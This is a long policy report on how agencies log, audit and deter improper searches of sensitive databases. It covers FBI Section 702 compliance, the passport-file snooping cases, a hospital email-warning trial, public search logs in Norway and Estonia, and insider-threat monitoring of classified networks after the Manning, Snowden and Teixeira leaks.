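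Audits also helped bring about the reforms, because reviewers discovered the accidental searches, the bad batches and the workarounds. But the results came slowly. The division saw violations rising around 2016, and the FBI did not change the default until 2021.

The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The inspector general relied on the division's findings and did not judge individual searches. The rates for earlier years come from samples, in which one person can change the result. From December 2023 to May 2024, the violation rate across all the searches reviewed was 5.29 percent, but it would have been 1.61 percent without one analyst who had misunderstood the rules. But the FBI's own auditors found a similar trend in samples that also covered other FISA data. In the year to March 2021, 82 percent of the searches they checked met the standard, compared with 96 percent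 in the nine months to March 2022.

### The filter tool that nobody logged

The FBI keeps most of its Section 702 data in one main search system, which from 2014 included a "participants filter". After a search, an employee could open a list of people who had communicated with a foreign target, see how often each person appeared in the results, and select one to read that person's messages.

The FBI did not treat this selection as a query, so the system didn't record it, require a reason or check for approval. An employee could search for a foreign target, which normally needs no lawyer's approval, and then pick an American from the list. The log would show only the search for the foreigner.

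Justice Department lawyers came across the filter in August 2024 while reviewing a field office. They could not have found it through the weekly logs, which did not record its use. The lawyers promptly told the FISC, and in February 2025 they concluded that each use was a separate query. The FBI switched the filter off that month, rebuilt the tool so that the system records every use and prompts the employee as it would for any other search, and switched the filter back on later in 2025.

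Nobody can now reconstruct how staff used the filter over those ten years. The division judged that most, but not all, of the searches would have met the three-part standard if the original search did. But any U.S. person queries made this way probably broke the rules on approval, written reasons and record-keeping. The division found no sign that staff had used the filter for sensitive searches or to look only for evidence of a crime, but this is weak reassurance because there were no records to check.

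The filter rarely gave FBI staff access to anything new, since it almost always showed messages that the first search had already returned. For that reason, staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board consider the privacy risk minimal. But the filter did let FBI staff single out one American from a mass of results, and the rules on U.S. person queries are meant to make them justify doing that.

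The filter also limits what the 98.6 percent compliance rate can prove. The rate covers only searches that the FBI had identified as U.S. person queries and excludes all uses of the filter, which was running for about ten of the 12 months measured.

The official rate also excludes mislabelled searches. The division checked 10,667 searches that staff had marked as not involving Americans, from 18 field offices and one headquarters division over two to three months each. It found that 64 were U.S. person queries, and 57 of those lacked the required approval. If those offices searched at the same pace and error rate all year, they alone would produce roughly 260 to 390 mislabelled searches, more than all the violations counted in the official rate. The estimate is rough because one employee working from outdated guidance made more than half of the labelling errors found.

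The FISC ruled on filtering tools again in 2026, but the ruling was secret, and there was a dispute over releasing it. The FBI's experience already suggests that, besides reading logs, reviewers need to watch people use the system, list every function that can pull up someone's data, and check that each one leaves a record.

### A shrinking audit office and tired searchers

Attorney General William Barr authorised the FBI's internal audit office in 2020 in response to the earlier scandals, and specified that an assistant director, a senior FBI official, should lead it. The office never filled all its posts. During the inspector general's review, its national security unit had three FBI employees and three contract auditors, with more than a dozen posts vacant. It had no lawyer of its own. The office had proposed candidates for some of the vacancies, but a government hiring freeze began in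 January 2025.

In March 2025 the FBI told the audit office's staff that the office would become part of the Inspection Division and lose its assistant director, who resigned the next month. The staff said their mission had not changed, and a year later the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff reported that the office still had the same function and staffing, with seven auditors. The inspector general praised the auditors' work but couldn't yet assess the effect of the move. The auditors' own leader is now less senior and may find it harder to challenge other parts of the bureau.

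The FBI's auditors and the National Security Division were both checking every U.S. person query. The inspector general considered much of this work duplicative and recommended that the division keep reviewing every query, because it is independent of the FBI and has more expertise, while the FBI's auditors concentrate on what the division doesn't cover. The 2024 law required the full audit only until 20 April 2026 at the latest. The FBI had promised in September 2025 to keep working with the division to review every U.S. person query, but it could drop that commitment more easily than a legal requirement.

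Several witnesses described "audit fatigue", meaning that employees avoided searches because they expected paperwork and repeated questions afterwards. Some employees called the penalties "FISA jail", but the penalties were rare. Of more than 800 cases the FBI decided between June 2023 and November 2024, it found negligence in six and referred one employee for investigation of suspected intentional or reckless misconduct.

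FBI and Justice Department officials worry that staff are now skipping searches that could reveal a threat. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Nobody who ran searches told the inspector general that they were reluctant themselves; they had only heard that colleagues were. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has studied why the number of searches fell. Some of the decline is surely good, since the searches that stopped include some that staff never meant to make or could not justify.

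One mid-sized field office is a modest counterexample. Since June 2023 it has required written reasons and a lawyer's approval for every Section 702 search, including those about foreigners. Its lawyers said the workload was reasonable, and agents and analysts liked having a record that could protect them later. But the office volunteered for the extra checks, so busier or less willing offices may not have the same experience.

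Heavy auditing can also push people towards methods that leave less evidence. The Justice Department has heard anecdotally that some staff may be reading Section 702 data by hand instead of searching it. This would be slower, could expose more Americans' messages, and would leave no query for an auditor to review.

### A warrant or better internal review?

Senator Ron Wyden and privacy advocates oppose renewing Section 702 without major reforms, and one of their long-standing goals is to require a judge's warrant to search for Americans' messages, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. The FBI's history gives them a strong argument. Its staff broke the search rules for years under internal supervision, and the people who decide which searches go ahead are still FBI lawyers and the deputy director, whereas a judge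 would be independent of the FBI.

The case for internal review rests on the improvement since 2021. Each U.S. person query has had one check before it runs and two afterwards, and reviewers now find few serious errors. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board say these searches have helped to stop threats to human life and critical infrastructure, and that they know of no comparable programme in US history with closer oversight. They also note that three federal appeals courts have allowed the government to collect Americans' messages incidentally without a warrant. Those rulings concern collection, while advocates of a warrant mainly want a judge's approval before the FBI searches the messages it already has.

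The effect of a warrant law would depend on the test a judge had to apply. Other parts of FISA require the government to show probable cause that the target of a wiretap is a foreign power or its agent. An American under attack by foreign hackers would not meet that test, although the FBI might have good reason to search for signs of the attack. The law would need a different test or an exception for victims, and a broad exception could allow many other searches.

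The workload is a weaker objection to court review than it used to be. A court could not have examined the nearly three million searches made in 2021, but the 2025 total was about 20 a day, and some of those would probably fall under an emergency exception.

In 2018 Congress placed the FBI under a limited warrant rule, which required it to get a FISC order before reading the results of certain searches made only for evidence of a crime. By September 2023 the FBI had never asked for one, even though the government had reported several searches that needed it. The FBI also told the court that it had run no U.S. person queries of this kind in one three-month period, a claim the court said "strains credulity". A judge can review only the searches the agency brings to court. A warrant rule would not have caught the filter searches, because the FBI did not consider them queries.

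A warrant would still add a decision by someone outside the executive branch before anyone reads the messages, which internal review can't provide. It would be most valuable for searches about politicians, journalists and campaign donors, where FBI leaders could have a stake in the results. It would need complete logs and outside audits, or staff could avoid the judge by mislabelling a search or using a tool whose searches nobody counts.

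### Where the law stands

Section 702 expired in June 2026 when Congress failed to renew it. Supporters had long warned of the dangers of a lapse, but CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* (2026) reported disagreement about its practical effects. Collection has continued because existing court orders allow it until 17 March 2027.

Sledge attributes the collapse in Democratic support to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a loyalist and former mortgage official, to temporarily lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which helps oversee the FBI's searches. Many Democrats evidently would not trust internal safeguards unless they trusted the people in charge of them.

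In November 2026, supporters were trying to renew the law before the start of the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted to act before the end of the session, warning that if Congress waited until early 2027, it would pass "a very different 702".

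## How much misuse do audits catch, and do they deter it?

Random audits usually miss someone who misuses a database once, but they are almost certain to catch someone who does it thousands of times, as long as somebody reads the sampled searches. Automated alerts and lists of sensitive names catch some of the misuse that random audits miss. There is less evidence on whether audits deter misuse. The strongest results come from a hospital and from Norway's public tax lists, where snooping dropped steeply once people knew that someone would notice.

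### The odds in a random sample

Suppose reviewers pick queries at random. Let *r* be the share of queries they read, and *d* the chance that a reviewer who reads an improper query recognises it as improper. The chance that they catch any one improper query is then *r* times *d*, and the chance that they miss it is 1 − *rd*. Someone who makes *n* improper queries escapes only if the reviewers miss every one. The chance of catching that person at least once is therefore:

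1 − (1 − *rd*)ⁿ

If an agency reviews 3 percent of its queries and its reviewers recognise misuse 30 percent of the time, to use illustrative figures, each improper query has a 0.9 percent chance of being caught.

| Improper queries by one person | Chance of catching that person |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 4.4% |
| 77 | 50% |
| 332 | 95% |
| 2,000 | Almost 100% (about 1 in 70 million would escape) |

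A stalker who checks a former partner's movements every day will probably end up in the sample. But someone who only wants her new address needs one query, as does someone paid to find out whether a woman is an undercover officer. On these figures, the audit would miss that query 99 times in 100. Whether such a small risk deters anyone depends largely on whether staff know how small it is.

Reading more of the log helps only up to a point. Even if reviewers read every query, they would catch only 30 percent of the people who made a single improper one, because they would not recognise the other queries as improper. Recorded reasons, shift rosters and case files raise *d* by helping reviewers recognise improper queries. An agency could measure its own *d* by planting improper queries in the log and counting how many its reviewers find.

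Checking more queries also takes a lot of staff time. At five minutes per query, checking 3 percent of the 700,000 queries made each month at West Midlands Police, or 21,000, would occupy about ten full-time staff. If the force checked only five queries a day, someone with 2,000 improper searches in the log would have a 12 percent chance of being caught. If nobody reads the log, as happened for months in Shively, Kentucky, the chance is zero.

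The formula overstates the chance of catching careful abusers, because it treats every query as an independent chance to spot them. Suppose three abusers in ten leave traces that reviewers always recognise, while the other seven always enter a believable case number and fool every reviewer. The average *d* is still 30 percent, but the agency will never catch more than three in ten, even after 2,000 queries each. Reviewers can catch more if they look up the person's other recent searches along with each sampled one, since a fortieth search for the same car looks odd even if the stated reason is believable.

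### Automated alerts and the base-rate problem

Software can check every query instead of a sample. Anomaly detection compares each query with what is normal for that user or job and flags unusual ones, such as a search for someone who shares the user's surname, a search made off duty, or a long run of searches for one person.

Improper queries are rare, so even a low rate of false alarms produces far more false alerts than true ones. Suppose that 100 of a million queries are improper, and that the software flags 90 percent of the improper queries and 1 percent of the proper ones. It will produce 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones. Only about one alert in 112 will point to misuse, even though the software classifies about 99 percent of all queries correctly.

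The alerts are still far more useful than a random sample of the same size, which would contain about one improper query, compared with 90 among the alerts. But at a *d* of 30 percent, reviewers would recognise only 27 of the 90, and *d* would probably fall as they got used to dismissing alerts. Reviewing the alerts at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours. Honest staff would have to explain thousands of proper searches, which could cause the audit fatigue that FBI witnesses described.

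For half the alerts to be correct, the agency would have to cut its false alarm rate from 1 percent to about 0.009 percent without missing more misuse. A stricter alert threshold would reduce false alarms, but the agency would normally miss more misuse as a result.

Counting alerts by person helps identify repeat offenders. If the million queries came from 10,000 users who made 100 each, an honest user would set off one false alarm on average, while someone who made 50 improper searches would set off about 45 alerts and stand out. Someone who made a single improper search would set off about two, but roughly a quarter of honest users would set off two or more by chance.

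In practice, false alarms are spread less evenly among users. A detective who handles domestic violence cases may search for the same people every week for good reasons, and the software will keep flagging her unless it can also read the case files. Crude tests have false alarm rates well above 1 percent. The Minnesota auditor's pattern test matched more than half of all users, far too many to investigate. A corrupt officer who searches for one person under a plausible case number may not look unusual at all, so a 90 percent detection rate is probably unrealistic for that kind of misuse.

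### What the passport review found

Reviewers can also start with the people staff are most likely to look up. The US State Department's inspector general did this in 2008, after news reports that staff had improperly opened the passport files of presidential candidates Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton and John McCain. The passport database covered about 127 million people, and about 20,500 accounts could open it.

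Duda (2008), in *Controls and Notification for Access to Passport Records*, told the Senate that his team had chosen 150 prominent people and counted how often users opened their passport records between September 2002 and March 2008. The names came from sources such as Forbes magazine's rich list and Google's most searched names (Associated Press, 2008). Users had opened the records of 127 of the 150 people, or 85 percent, for a total of 4,148 hits. Nine files had more than 100 hits each. For one person, 77 users had searched the records 356 times, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Passport Files* (2008).

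These figures raise suspicion of misuse but do not measure it. The inspector general did not determine which hits were improper, and passport and border staff have proper reasons to open the files of people who travel a lot. An official also explained in *State Depart's Report on Passport Records Access* (2008) that a single look-up can count as several hits. Finding a record is one hit, opening its pages is at least two more, and printing adds another. At three or four hits each, the 4,148 hits would be only about 1,000 to 1,400 look-ups.

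Duda acknowledged that the department had no criteria for deciding whether 85 percent was unusually high. A second sample of 150 ordinary passport holders would have given him a baseline, and a large gap between the two groups would have been much better evidence of snooping.

The review was more conclusive about the department's alarms, which alerted staff when someone opened the file of a person on a list of well-known people. Staff then checked that the access was authorised. The department discovered the candidates' cases this way. But in March 2008 the list had only 38 names, and two people monitored the alarms. The acting inspector general, Harold Geisel, agreed at the hearing that no alarm would sound if an employee looked up a neighbour or a former girlfriend. The department soon expanded the list to more than 1,000 names, raised the number of monitors to eight, closed almost half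 the accounts and started random audits. Even the longer list covered fewer than one in 100,000 of the people in the database.

The investigation that followed found people who had been snooping for years. One man viewed the passport applications of more than 125 celebrities and others between 2003 and 2005, according to the Department of Justice's *Fifth Person Pleads Guilty to Illegally Accessing Confidential Passport Files*. Under the illustrative figures above, a random audit would have had about a 68 percent chance of catching him. Another offender, a network administrator, looked up about 60 people in a year, including colleagues and relatives. He was the twelfth person to plead guilty, according to the Department of Justice's *State Department Contract Employee Pleads Guilty to Illegally Accessing Confidential Passport Files*.

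The Washington Times (2009) reported that at least 11 more workers received only warnings or admonishments. One of them had opened files more than 40 times but escaped charges because the time limit for prosecution had passed. Several said they had acted out of boredom or curiosity. Five said either that nobody had told them in training that snooping was illegal, or that instructors had suggested looking up celebrities or relatives for practice. These may be excuses, but if some are true, a prompt warning could have stopped those employees.

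### A warning the same night

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial of such a warning with 444 staff at a large academic medical centre. Between January and July 2018, the hospital's monitoring system flagged each of them for opening the record of a patient they were not treating and had no permission to look up. About half received an email that night saying that the system had identified them as opening a record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access violated privacy. The others received no email. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

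| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 219 | 225 |
| Staff who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further improper accesses | 4 | 326 |

The share of staff who reoffended was 95 percent lower in the warned group, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The most likely explanation is that the emails worked, but the published account has weaknesses. According to the text, the hospital chose at random whom to warn, but the title describes the trial as "nonrandomized" without explanation, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The methods section also describes a statistical test of hospitals' Medicaid costs that is unrelated to the trial and looks left over from another paper. One of the three authors worked for Protenus, a company that sells this kind of monitoring to hospitals.

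The trial covered one hospital for seven months and measured only whether people who had already been caught did it again, so it does not show how many others were deterred from a first look because they knew about the monitoring. The system would also have missed a warned employee who asked a colleague on the patient's care team to look instead.

Sixty percent of the unwarned staff did not reoffend during the trial either, perhaps because they had already seen what they wanted. Among those who did reoffend, 313 of the 326 further accesses were to the same patient's record as before. This is more consistent with checking on someone they knew than with general browsing.

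The hospital knew who was treating each patient, so it could tell fairly easily who had no legitimate reason to open a record, and it later confirmed that all the flagged accesses were breaches. A police force has no comparable list of the officers entitled to look up each citizen. If it sent an automatic email for every alert in the example above, 99 percent would go to people who had done nothing wrong, and staff would soon learn to ignore the emails.

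The hospital result suggests that near-certain detection can change behaviour without a severe penalty, at least for a few months. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a survey of 303 staff at a large Taiwanese medical centre, is weaker evidence because it measured intentions rather than behaviour. Staff who thought sanctions were more certain or more severe were more likely to say they would follow the privacy rules.

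### Letting people see who searched for them

Norway has the best evidence on what happens when people can see who looked them up. Norwegians' incomes and taxes are public by law, and from 2001 anyone with an internet connection could search them in seconds. According to the economist Perez-Truglia, most visitors used the lists to snoop on friends, relatives and others they knew. In 2014 the government ended anonymous searching, so that anyone could find out who had looked at their tax details.

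The number of searches fell by 88 percent, from 17 million in 2013 to just over 2 million the next year, NewsInEnglish.no reported. It was still only 1.6 million in 2018, according to The Local's *How much tax are people paying in Norway* (2019). Almost as many people logged in as before, but most now came to see who had searched for them.

According to the Norwegian Tax Administration's *Search the tax lists*, people can still see the name, year of birth and postal area of anyone who looks them up, and each user can view at most 500 people a month. The searcher risks only the embarrassment of a neighbour or colleague finding out, and faces no fine.

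The fall was large and lasting, but the searchers were members of the public using lists they were allowed to use. An official can claim that a search was part of the job, and may never meet the person they looked up. Nobody knows how many of the lost searches had a good purpose, such as checking on a suspected tax evader, and Perez-Truglia warns that naming searchers can also discourage legitimate uses. Norway does not apply the same openness to its own tax officials. According to the Norwegian Tax Administration's *My personal data*, people who ask for their personal data do not receive logs of who has looked them up in the agency's systems.

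Estonia does extend the idea to officials. The Data Tracker on the state portal shows people which public bodies have used their data, when, and why. It does not cover everything, because each body that runs a database has to build its own connection to the tracker, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Data tracker*. The University of Tartu's *Tracking personal data usage in Estonian information systems*, a proposal for a student thesis, raises the possibility that people cannot see which details someone looked up, which employee did it, or the reason. If the tracker shows only the name of a hospital or ministry, a woman cannot tell that the person who searched for her was her former husband.

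Maarja Kirss of the Estonian data protection authority told Plantera, in *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse*, that the tracker prevents violations. Penalties are small, typically up to €100, so any deterrent must come mainly from the risk of exposure. The Norwegian figures make this plausible, but Kirss gave no numbers on misuse before and after the tracker was introduced.

ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale* reported that the tracker had also revealed unlawful queries that government systems were making automatically. Like the FBI's accidental searches of Section 702 data, these came from how the software worked, not from a nosy employee. They left people with entries they could not explain, such as a doctor opening their data when they had not had a recent appointment. A person who sees many such entries may well overlook one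 that records deliberate misuse.

The big advantage of open logs over the other methods is that the number of people checking grows with the number of people in the database. Suppose one person in five checks the log and half of those who do would recognise an improper search. A single improper query would then have a 10 percent chance of being discovered, about 11 times the chance in the random audit above, and the agency would need no extra reviewers. The benefit is much smaller for police and intelligence searches because agencies would have to hide or delay many entries.

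### What each method finds and misses

| Method | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random review | Habitual misuse, whoever the target is | People who make only one or a few improper searches, and false reasons that sound convincing |
| Anomaly detection | Heavy or odd searching, often soon after it starts | Misuse that looks like ordinary work, and single searches lost among false alarms |
| Alerts on listed names | Even one search for a politician or celebrity on the list | Searches for neighbours, former partners and everyone else off the list |
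| Looking back at likely targets | Old searches that nobody questioned at the time | Little-known victims, and cases too old to prosecute |
| Logs open to the person searched | Even one search by somebody the person knows | Searches by strangers, entries the agency withholds, and victims who never check |

Random review is still useful alongside more targeted methods because it means any lookup might be checked. If staff know that only lookups of celebrities trigger an alert, they know they can safely look up a neighbour.

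None of these methods is likely to catch an officer who looks up a little-known person once, for money or to help a political ally, and gives a believable reason. A sample would probably miss a single search, the software would find nothing unusual to flag, and the victim would not recognise the officer's name. Only pre-approval by someone with no stake in the answer could stop such a search.

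## How is access to classified systems logged, and who watches the administrators?

US agencies must log logins, file access, printing and copying on classified networks, and must be able to record a user's keystrokes and screen. Their technology offices review some of these records. Separate insider threat teams look for suspicious behaviour and are supposed to watch administrators especially closely. But the government built this system mainly in response to leaks, so it focuses on people who take secrets out. It could easily miss an official who looks up a former partner or a political rival but doesn't share what they find.

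### What the rules require

In 2010 WikiLeaks published hundreds of thousands of US military and diplomatic records that Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, had copied. President Obama responded with *Executive Order 13587* (2011). It told agencies with classified networks to appoint a senior official to oversee the protection of secrets, set up a programme to detect insider threats, and report every year on their own compliance. It also created the National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF), led by the attorney general and the director of national intelligence, to write common standards.

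*Collection and Sharing of Audit Data* (2011), a standard from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also called ICS 500-27, requires intelligence agencies to log every attempt to open, change or delete a file. They must also log printing, copying to external devices, changes to accounts and any access to the audit log itself. Each entry gives the time, the type of event, the system, the user, the file or device involved, and whether the attempt succeeded. Agencies must review the data at least weekly. The standard has no field for the user's reason for access, although individual databases can include one, as the FBI's search system does for Section 702 data.

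The White House's *National Insider Threat Policy*, issued in November 2012, extended monitoring to users of classified networks across the executive branch. A 2014 directive, CNSSD 504, defined "user activity monitoring" as the ability to observe and record what a person does on any device that accesses government information. According to NITTF's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM*, agencies must be able to record keystrokes, screen images and the full content of emails and chats. They must also be able to track a document after someone renames or moves it, and link all this activity to a specific user.

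The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogues security measures for federal systems in SP 800-53. One measure, which CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users* reproduces, lets only a few chosen privileged users manage logging, as the FBI's policy for police databases does. Open Security Architecture lists other options from the catalogue, such as giving some users read-only access to logs and storing logs on a machine with a different operating system, so that a flaw in one system is less likely to expose both. Tamper-evident logs add further protection.

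### Who reads the records, and what makes them look closer

An agency's chief information officer normally audits logins, files and system settings. A separate insider threat team, often called a hub, runs user activity monitoring. The hub can combine the results with personnel files, travel records, financial disclosures, polygraph reports and disciplinary records. NITTF's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) warns agencies not to substitute ordinary audits for user activity monitoring, because audit logs do not usually capture screens or keystrokes.

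Nobody could watch every screen, so the hub sets triggers, which are rules that raise an alert when activity matches them. The triggers are usually secret, but ICS 500-27 lists events that call for further analysis, including downloading or printing to a local device, using administrator powers after hours, and switching off the audit mechanism.

When an alert appears, an analyst first looks for an innocent explanation. The personnel file might show, for example, that someone who has started opening unfamiliar documents has changed jobs. If the analyst is still concerned, the hub can open an inquiry or pass the case to the security office, the inspector general or the FBI. The law requires agencies to tell the FBI immediately if classified information may have gone to a foreign power.

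The chief information officer's staff install the monitoring software, but they also include the largest concentration of administrators and other privileged users. The NITTF guide therefore advises hubs to keep the details of their monitoring plans from those staff and to monitor privileged users more than other employees. Some hubs also store their data on a separate network.

Hub analysts need watching too, since they can see colleagues' messages and personal records. ICS 500-27 requires agencies to monitor the staff who handle audit data, and several hubs have supervisors, peers or outsiders review what their analysts do. The 2025 case of Nathan Laatsch, a computer specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division, shows why. He was under arrest by the end of May, according to Nextgov's *From trusted insider to threat* (2025), after allegedly trying to pass handwritten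 notes from top secret material to someone he believed was a foreign agent. Monitoring software can record which documents a person opens but not what they copy onto paper.

Monitoring also has gaps. Some agencies have struggled to install it on networks for special access programmes, which hold some of the government's most tightly restricted secrets, and rely on local audit tools instead. Those networks are also the hardest for outsiders to check, because any reviewer needs permission to see the secret work.

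### Three leaks and their logs

Manning's downloads left logs, but nobody acted on them in time to stop her. While working in Iraq in 2009 and 2010, she used a free program called Wget to automatically copy more than 250,000 State Department cables, and she carried material out on discs. The authorities learned of it when Adrian Lamo, a hacker she had confided in online, reported her. Prosecutors at her court martial then used server logs to reconstruct her searches and downloads.

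Chelsea Manning downloaded 250,000 cables, far more than any analyst would read for work, so even a simple alert on the number of downloads would probably have flagged her. But Defense Department officials told the Senate in 2011 that the department had only a limited ability to detect unusual behaviour on its classified networks.

In Edward Snowden's case, the records were incomplete. Snowden was a contractor in Hawaii who had worked as a system administrator. The Defense Department's inspector general says he took about 1.5 million documents from the NSA between August 2012 and May 2013. He began ten months after the executive order was issued. The order had made the NSA and the Defense Department jointly responsible for developing technical safeguards for classified networks, according to DVIDS's *Obama Announces New Classified Information Safeguards*.

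The New York Times reported in December 2013 that the NSA's Hawaii site lacked the agency's up-to-date monitoring software, and that investigators might never learn everything Snowden had taken. Snowden told Wired the next year that he had taken far fewer documents than officials claimed. He said he had left investigators traces showing which files he had copied and which he had only opened, but he believed investigators had missed them.

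Edward Snowden's job as a systems administrator gave him an innocent explanation for copying files in bulk. Administrators move large numbers of files to make backups and repair systems, so an alert for bulk copying will repeatedly flag honest administrators. According to The New York Times, someone questioned Snowden about his activity at least once, and he gave a plausible explanation about network maintenance. A complete log might have shown what he copied, but a reviewer would still have needed to check whether anyone had assigned him that maintenance.

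In the third case, supervisors noticed the warning signs themselves. Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard and shared secret documents in online chat groups. Memos that prosecutors filed in court describe three warnings:

- In September 2022, supervisors learned that he had taken notes on classified intelligence and told him to stop.
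- In October 2022, he asked unusually specific questions at an intelligence briefing, after an order to stop his "deep dives" into such material.
- In January 2023, a superior saw him viewing intelligence unrelated to his job.

The Air Force inspector general reported in December 2023 that three members of Teixeira's unit knew they had a duty to report him to security officials and deliberately did not. Some worried that the officials would overreact. The inspector general judged that if any of the three had reported him, the leaks might have ended several months earlier. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, and Teixeira later pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence.

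Government agencies also logged Teixeira's activity. After the documents became public in April 2023, one agency's records showed that he had opened one of them in February, and another's showed that he had searched classified reports for the word "leak". But the published accounts give no sign that anyone acted on these logs before then. The inspector general also found that the unit had no controls to monitor printing, although ICS 500-27 had listed printing as an event to log since 2011. He might have been caught sooner if the software had been better, or if a supervisor had called the security office.

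### What the NSA fixed after Snowden

The NSA started 40 security projects after Snowden's leak and told Congress in June 2015 that it had finished 34. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven that dealt with privileged access, which the auditors considered higher-risk. They visited four sites and found only two of the seven fully effective.

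| Project | Result |
|---|---|
| Sort administrators into tiers with different powers | Effective |
| Count administrators and remove powers they did not need | Effective |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partial: server racks unlocked at three of the four sites |
| Require two forms of authentication from administrators | Partial: did not cover all high-risk users |
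| Monitor privileged users with software | Not effective: did not cover all their activity |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective: the number rose |
| Reduce the number of staff allowed to move data on removable media | Not effective: the number rose |

The NSA could not show that it had cut the number of privileged users because it did not know how many it had started with. It had tracked them in a spreadsheet that it no longer had. After the leak, it revoked some users' privileges and made them reapply, then treated the new count as a reduction. The inspector general found that the number then rose steadily.

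The list of staff allowed to move data on removable media had a similar problem, because the file became corrupted in the months before the leak. The NSA again asked people to reapply, compared the applications with an estimate it could not support, and declared the project complete. The number of approved staff then rose for the next 12 months.

In August 2013, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said the agency would cut its system administrators by about 90 percent, Reuters reported. The auditors' findings do not prove that he failed to keep that promise, because the auditors counted a broader group of privileged users. But an agency without a reliable count cannot know whether it is monitoring everyone with privileged access.

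The NSA's chief information officer, Gregory Smithberger, called the progress "a good news story" and agreed with all the recommendations. He argued that the agency had needed to act quickly and that no measure could remove all insider risk. The inspector general accepted both points but said the agency should have had a plan and could have reduced the risk further. The auditors also noted that Smithberger's proposals did not extend software monitoring to every privileged user.

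A follow-up audit, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017), suggests that monitoring still had gaps four years after the leak. It recommended that the NSA identify every desktop computer on its network, decide how to monitor those without user activity monitoring software, and regularly test that the software was working. Eight of its ten recommendations, including this one, were unresolved when the report came out, meaning that the NSA had not agreed to them or had not proposed adequate action. The government blacked out most of the findings, so the public cannot tell how many computers went unmonitored or whether any belonged to administrators.

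The testing recommendation matters because monitoring software can stop sending data, and staff at the hub may then see no alerts and assume that all is well. An automatic check that every computer is still reporting would expose this and make it harder for an administrator to switch off monitoring unnoticed.

### Two-person control and separation of duties

Two-person control requires two authorised people to take part in a sensitive action. It can stop an administrator who wants to copy a server or delete a log, if the second person understands the action and is willing to refuse. But it can fail in practice. The NSA's racks were unlocked, so even if two people entered a machine room together, one could reach the equipment while the other was busy.

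The NSA's two forms of authentication make it harder to use a stolen password, but they do not stop an administrator who logs in properly and then misuses the account.

The main drawback of two-person control is the staff time it takes. If the administrators at one site make 200 changes a day that need a second person, and each check takes six minutes, the checks would take 20 hours a day, or the work of two and a half full-time staff. A site that needs a second administrator on duty day and night would have to employ about five more people to cover all the shifts. Emergency repairs would also take longer if the second person was not there. Like pre-approval of searches, two-person control is weaker when the second person is overworked or answers to the same manager.

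It makes sense to reserve two-person control for rare and dangerous actions. Tenable's *Dual Authorization* describes a NIST option that requires two people to approve moving or deleting audit records. This should add little work, because administrators seldom need to delete logs outside the normal schedule.

Separation of duties divides powers so that no one person can both misuse a system and hide the evidence. For example, one administrator might run a database while someone in another office controls its logs. They can work independently, so this causes fewer delays than two-person control. But it usually catches misuse only afterwards, and the log controller must be skilled enough to notice missing records. It can also slow repairs, because the administrator may need log data to find a fault. A site with only one or two technical staff may have nobody to fill the second role, and would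 then have to send its logs elsewhere.

### Recent changes

The Department of Defense's *The DoD Insider Threat Program* (2024), which took effect that December, strengthened the separation between administrators and hubs. It gives each part of the department's insider threat programme operational control over its monitoring tools, although the programme must consult the chief information officer. Under it, the department's inspector general will also evaluate the overall programme periodically, at their discretion.

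NIST updated SP 800-53 in August 2025 and describes the changes as mainly about software updates and patches (NIST, 2025). It did not change the baselines, the standard sets of controls for different levels of risk.

The specific rules for monitoring administrators are harder to assess. A 2016 version of CNSSD 504 added an annex on privileged users, but NITTF lists that version as unavailable to the public. The Defense Department's instruction cites a newer edition from September 2021. The October 2025 commentary in Nextgov cited the Laatsch case in calling for another update to the directive's minimum requirements.

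### Would these programmes notice an improper search?

The national policy defines an insider threat as someone who uses authorised access to harm the security of the United States, and gives espionage, terrorism and unauthorised disclosure as examples. An analyst who reads an ex-girlfriend's emails has abused that access but may not fit the definition. The Defense Department's broader 2024 definition covers destructive acts and any breach of law or policy that might cause harm through the loss or degradation of information, resources or capabilities. Even under that wording, an insider threat hub could reasonably conclude that a private search which leaked nothing was another office's responsibility.

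ICS 500-27 lists revealing misuse as one of the purposes of audit data, so the rules allow agencies to look for improper searches. These searches are hard to detect because someone who makes a single search during working hours, reads the result and closes the window has not downloaded, printed or disabled anything.

User activity monitoring is more useful once someone is under suspicion. Screen images and keystrokes could show exactly what the person searched for, what the search returned and whether they mentioned it in a chat. That is far better evidence than most police forces have, but it might not reveal the motive, and the hub needs a reason to look at it.

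Hubs could create triggers for personal misuse, such as an alert when an employee searches for the name of a spouse or other known contact. The national standards let hubs obtain records of employees' personal contacts when they need them to resolve a case. These alerts would miss affairs and feuds that nobody had reported. They would also use sensitive personal information about every employee, most of whom have done nothing wrong, and might need new legal authority.

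A better approach is to have a separate team check whether searches follow the rules, as the Justice Department does with the FBI. Log review also led the NSA to the man who searched for his former girlfriend's email addresses, although the inspector general's 2013 letter doesn't suggest that he leaked anything.

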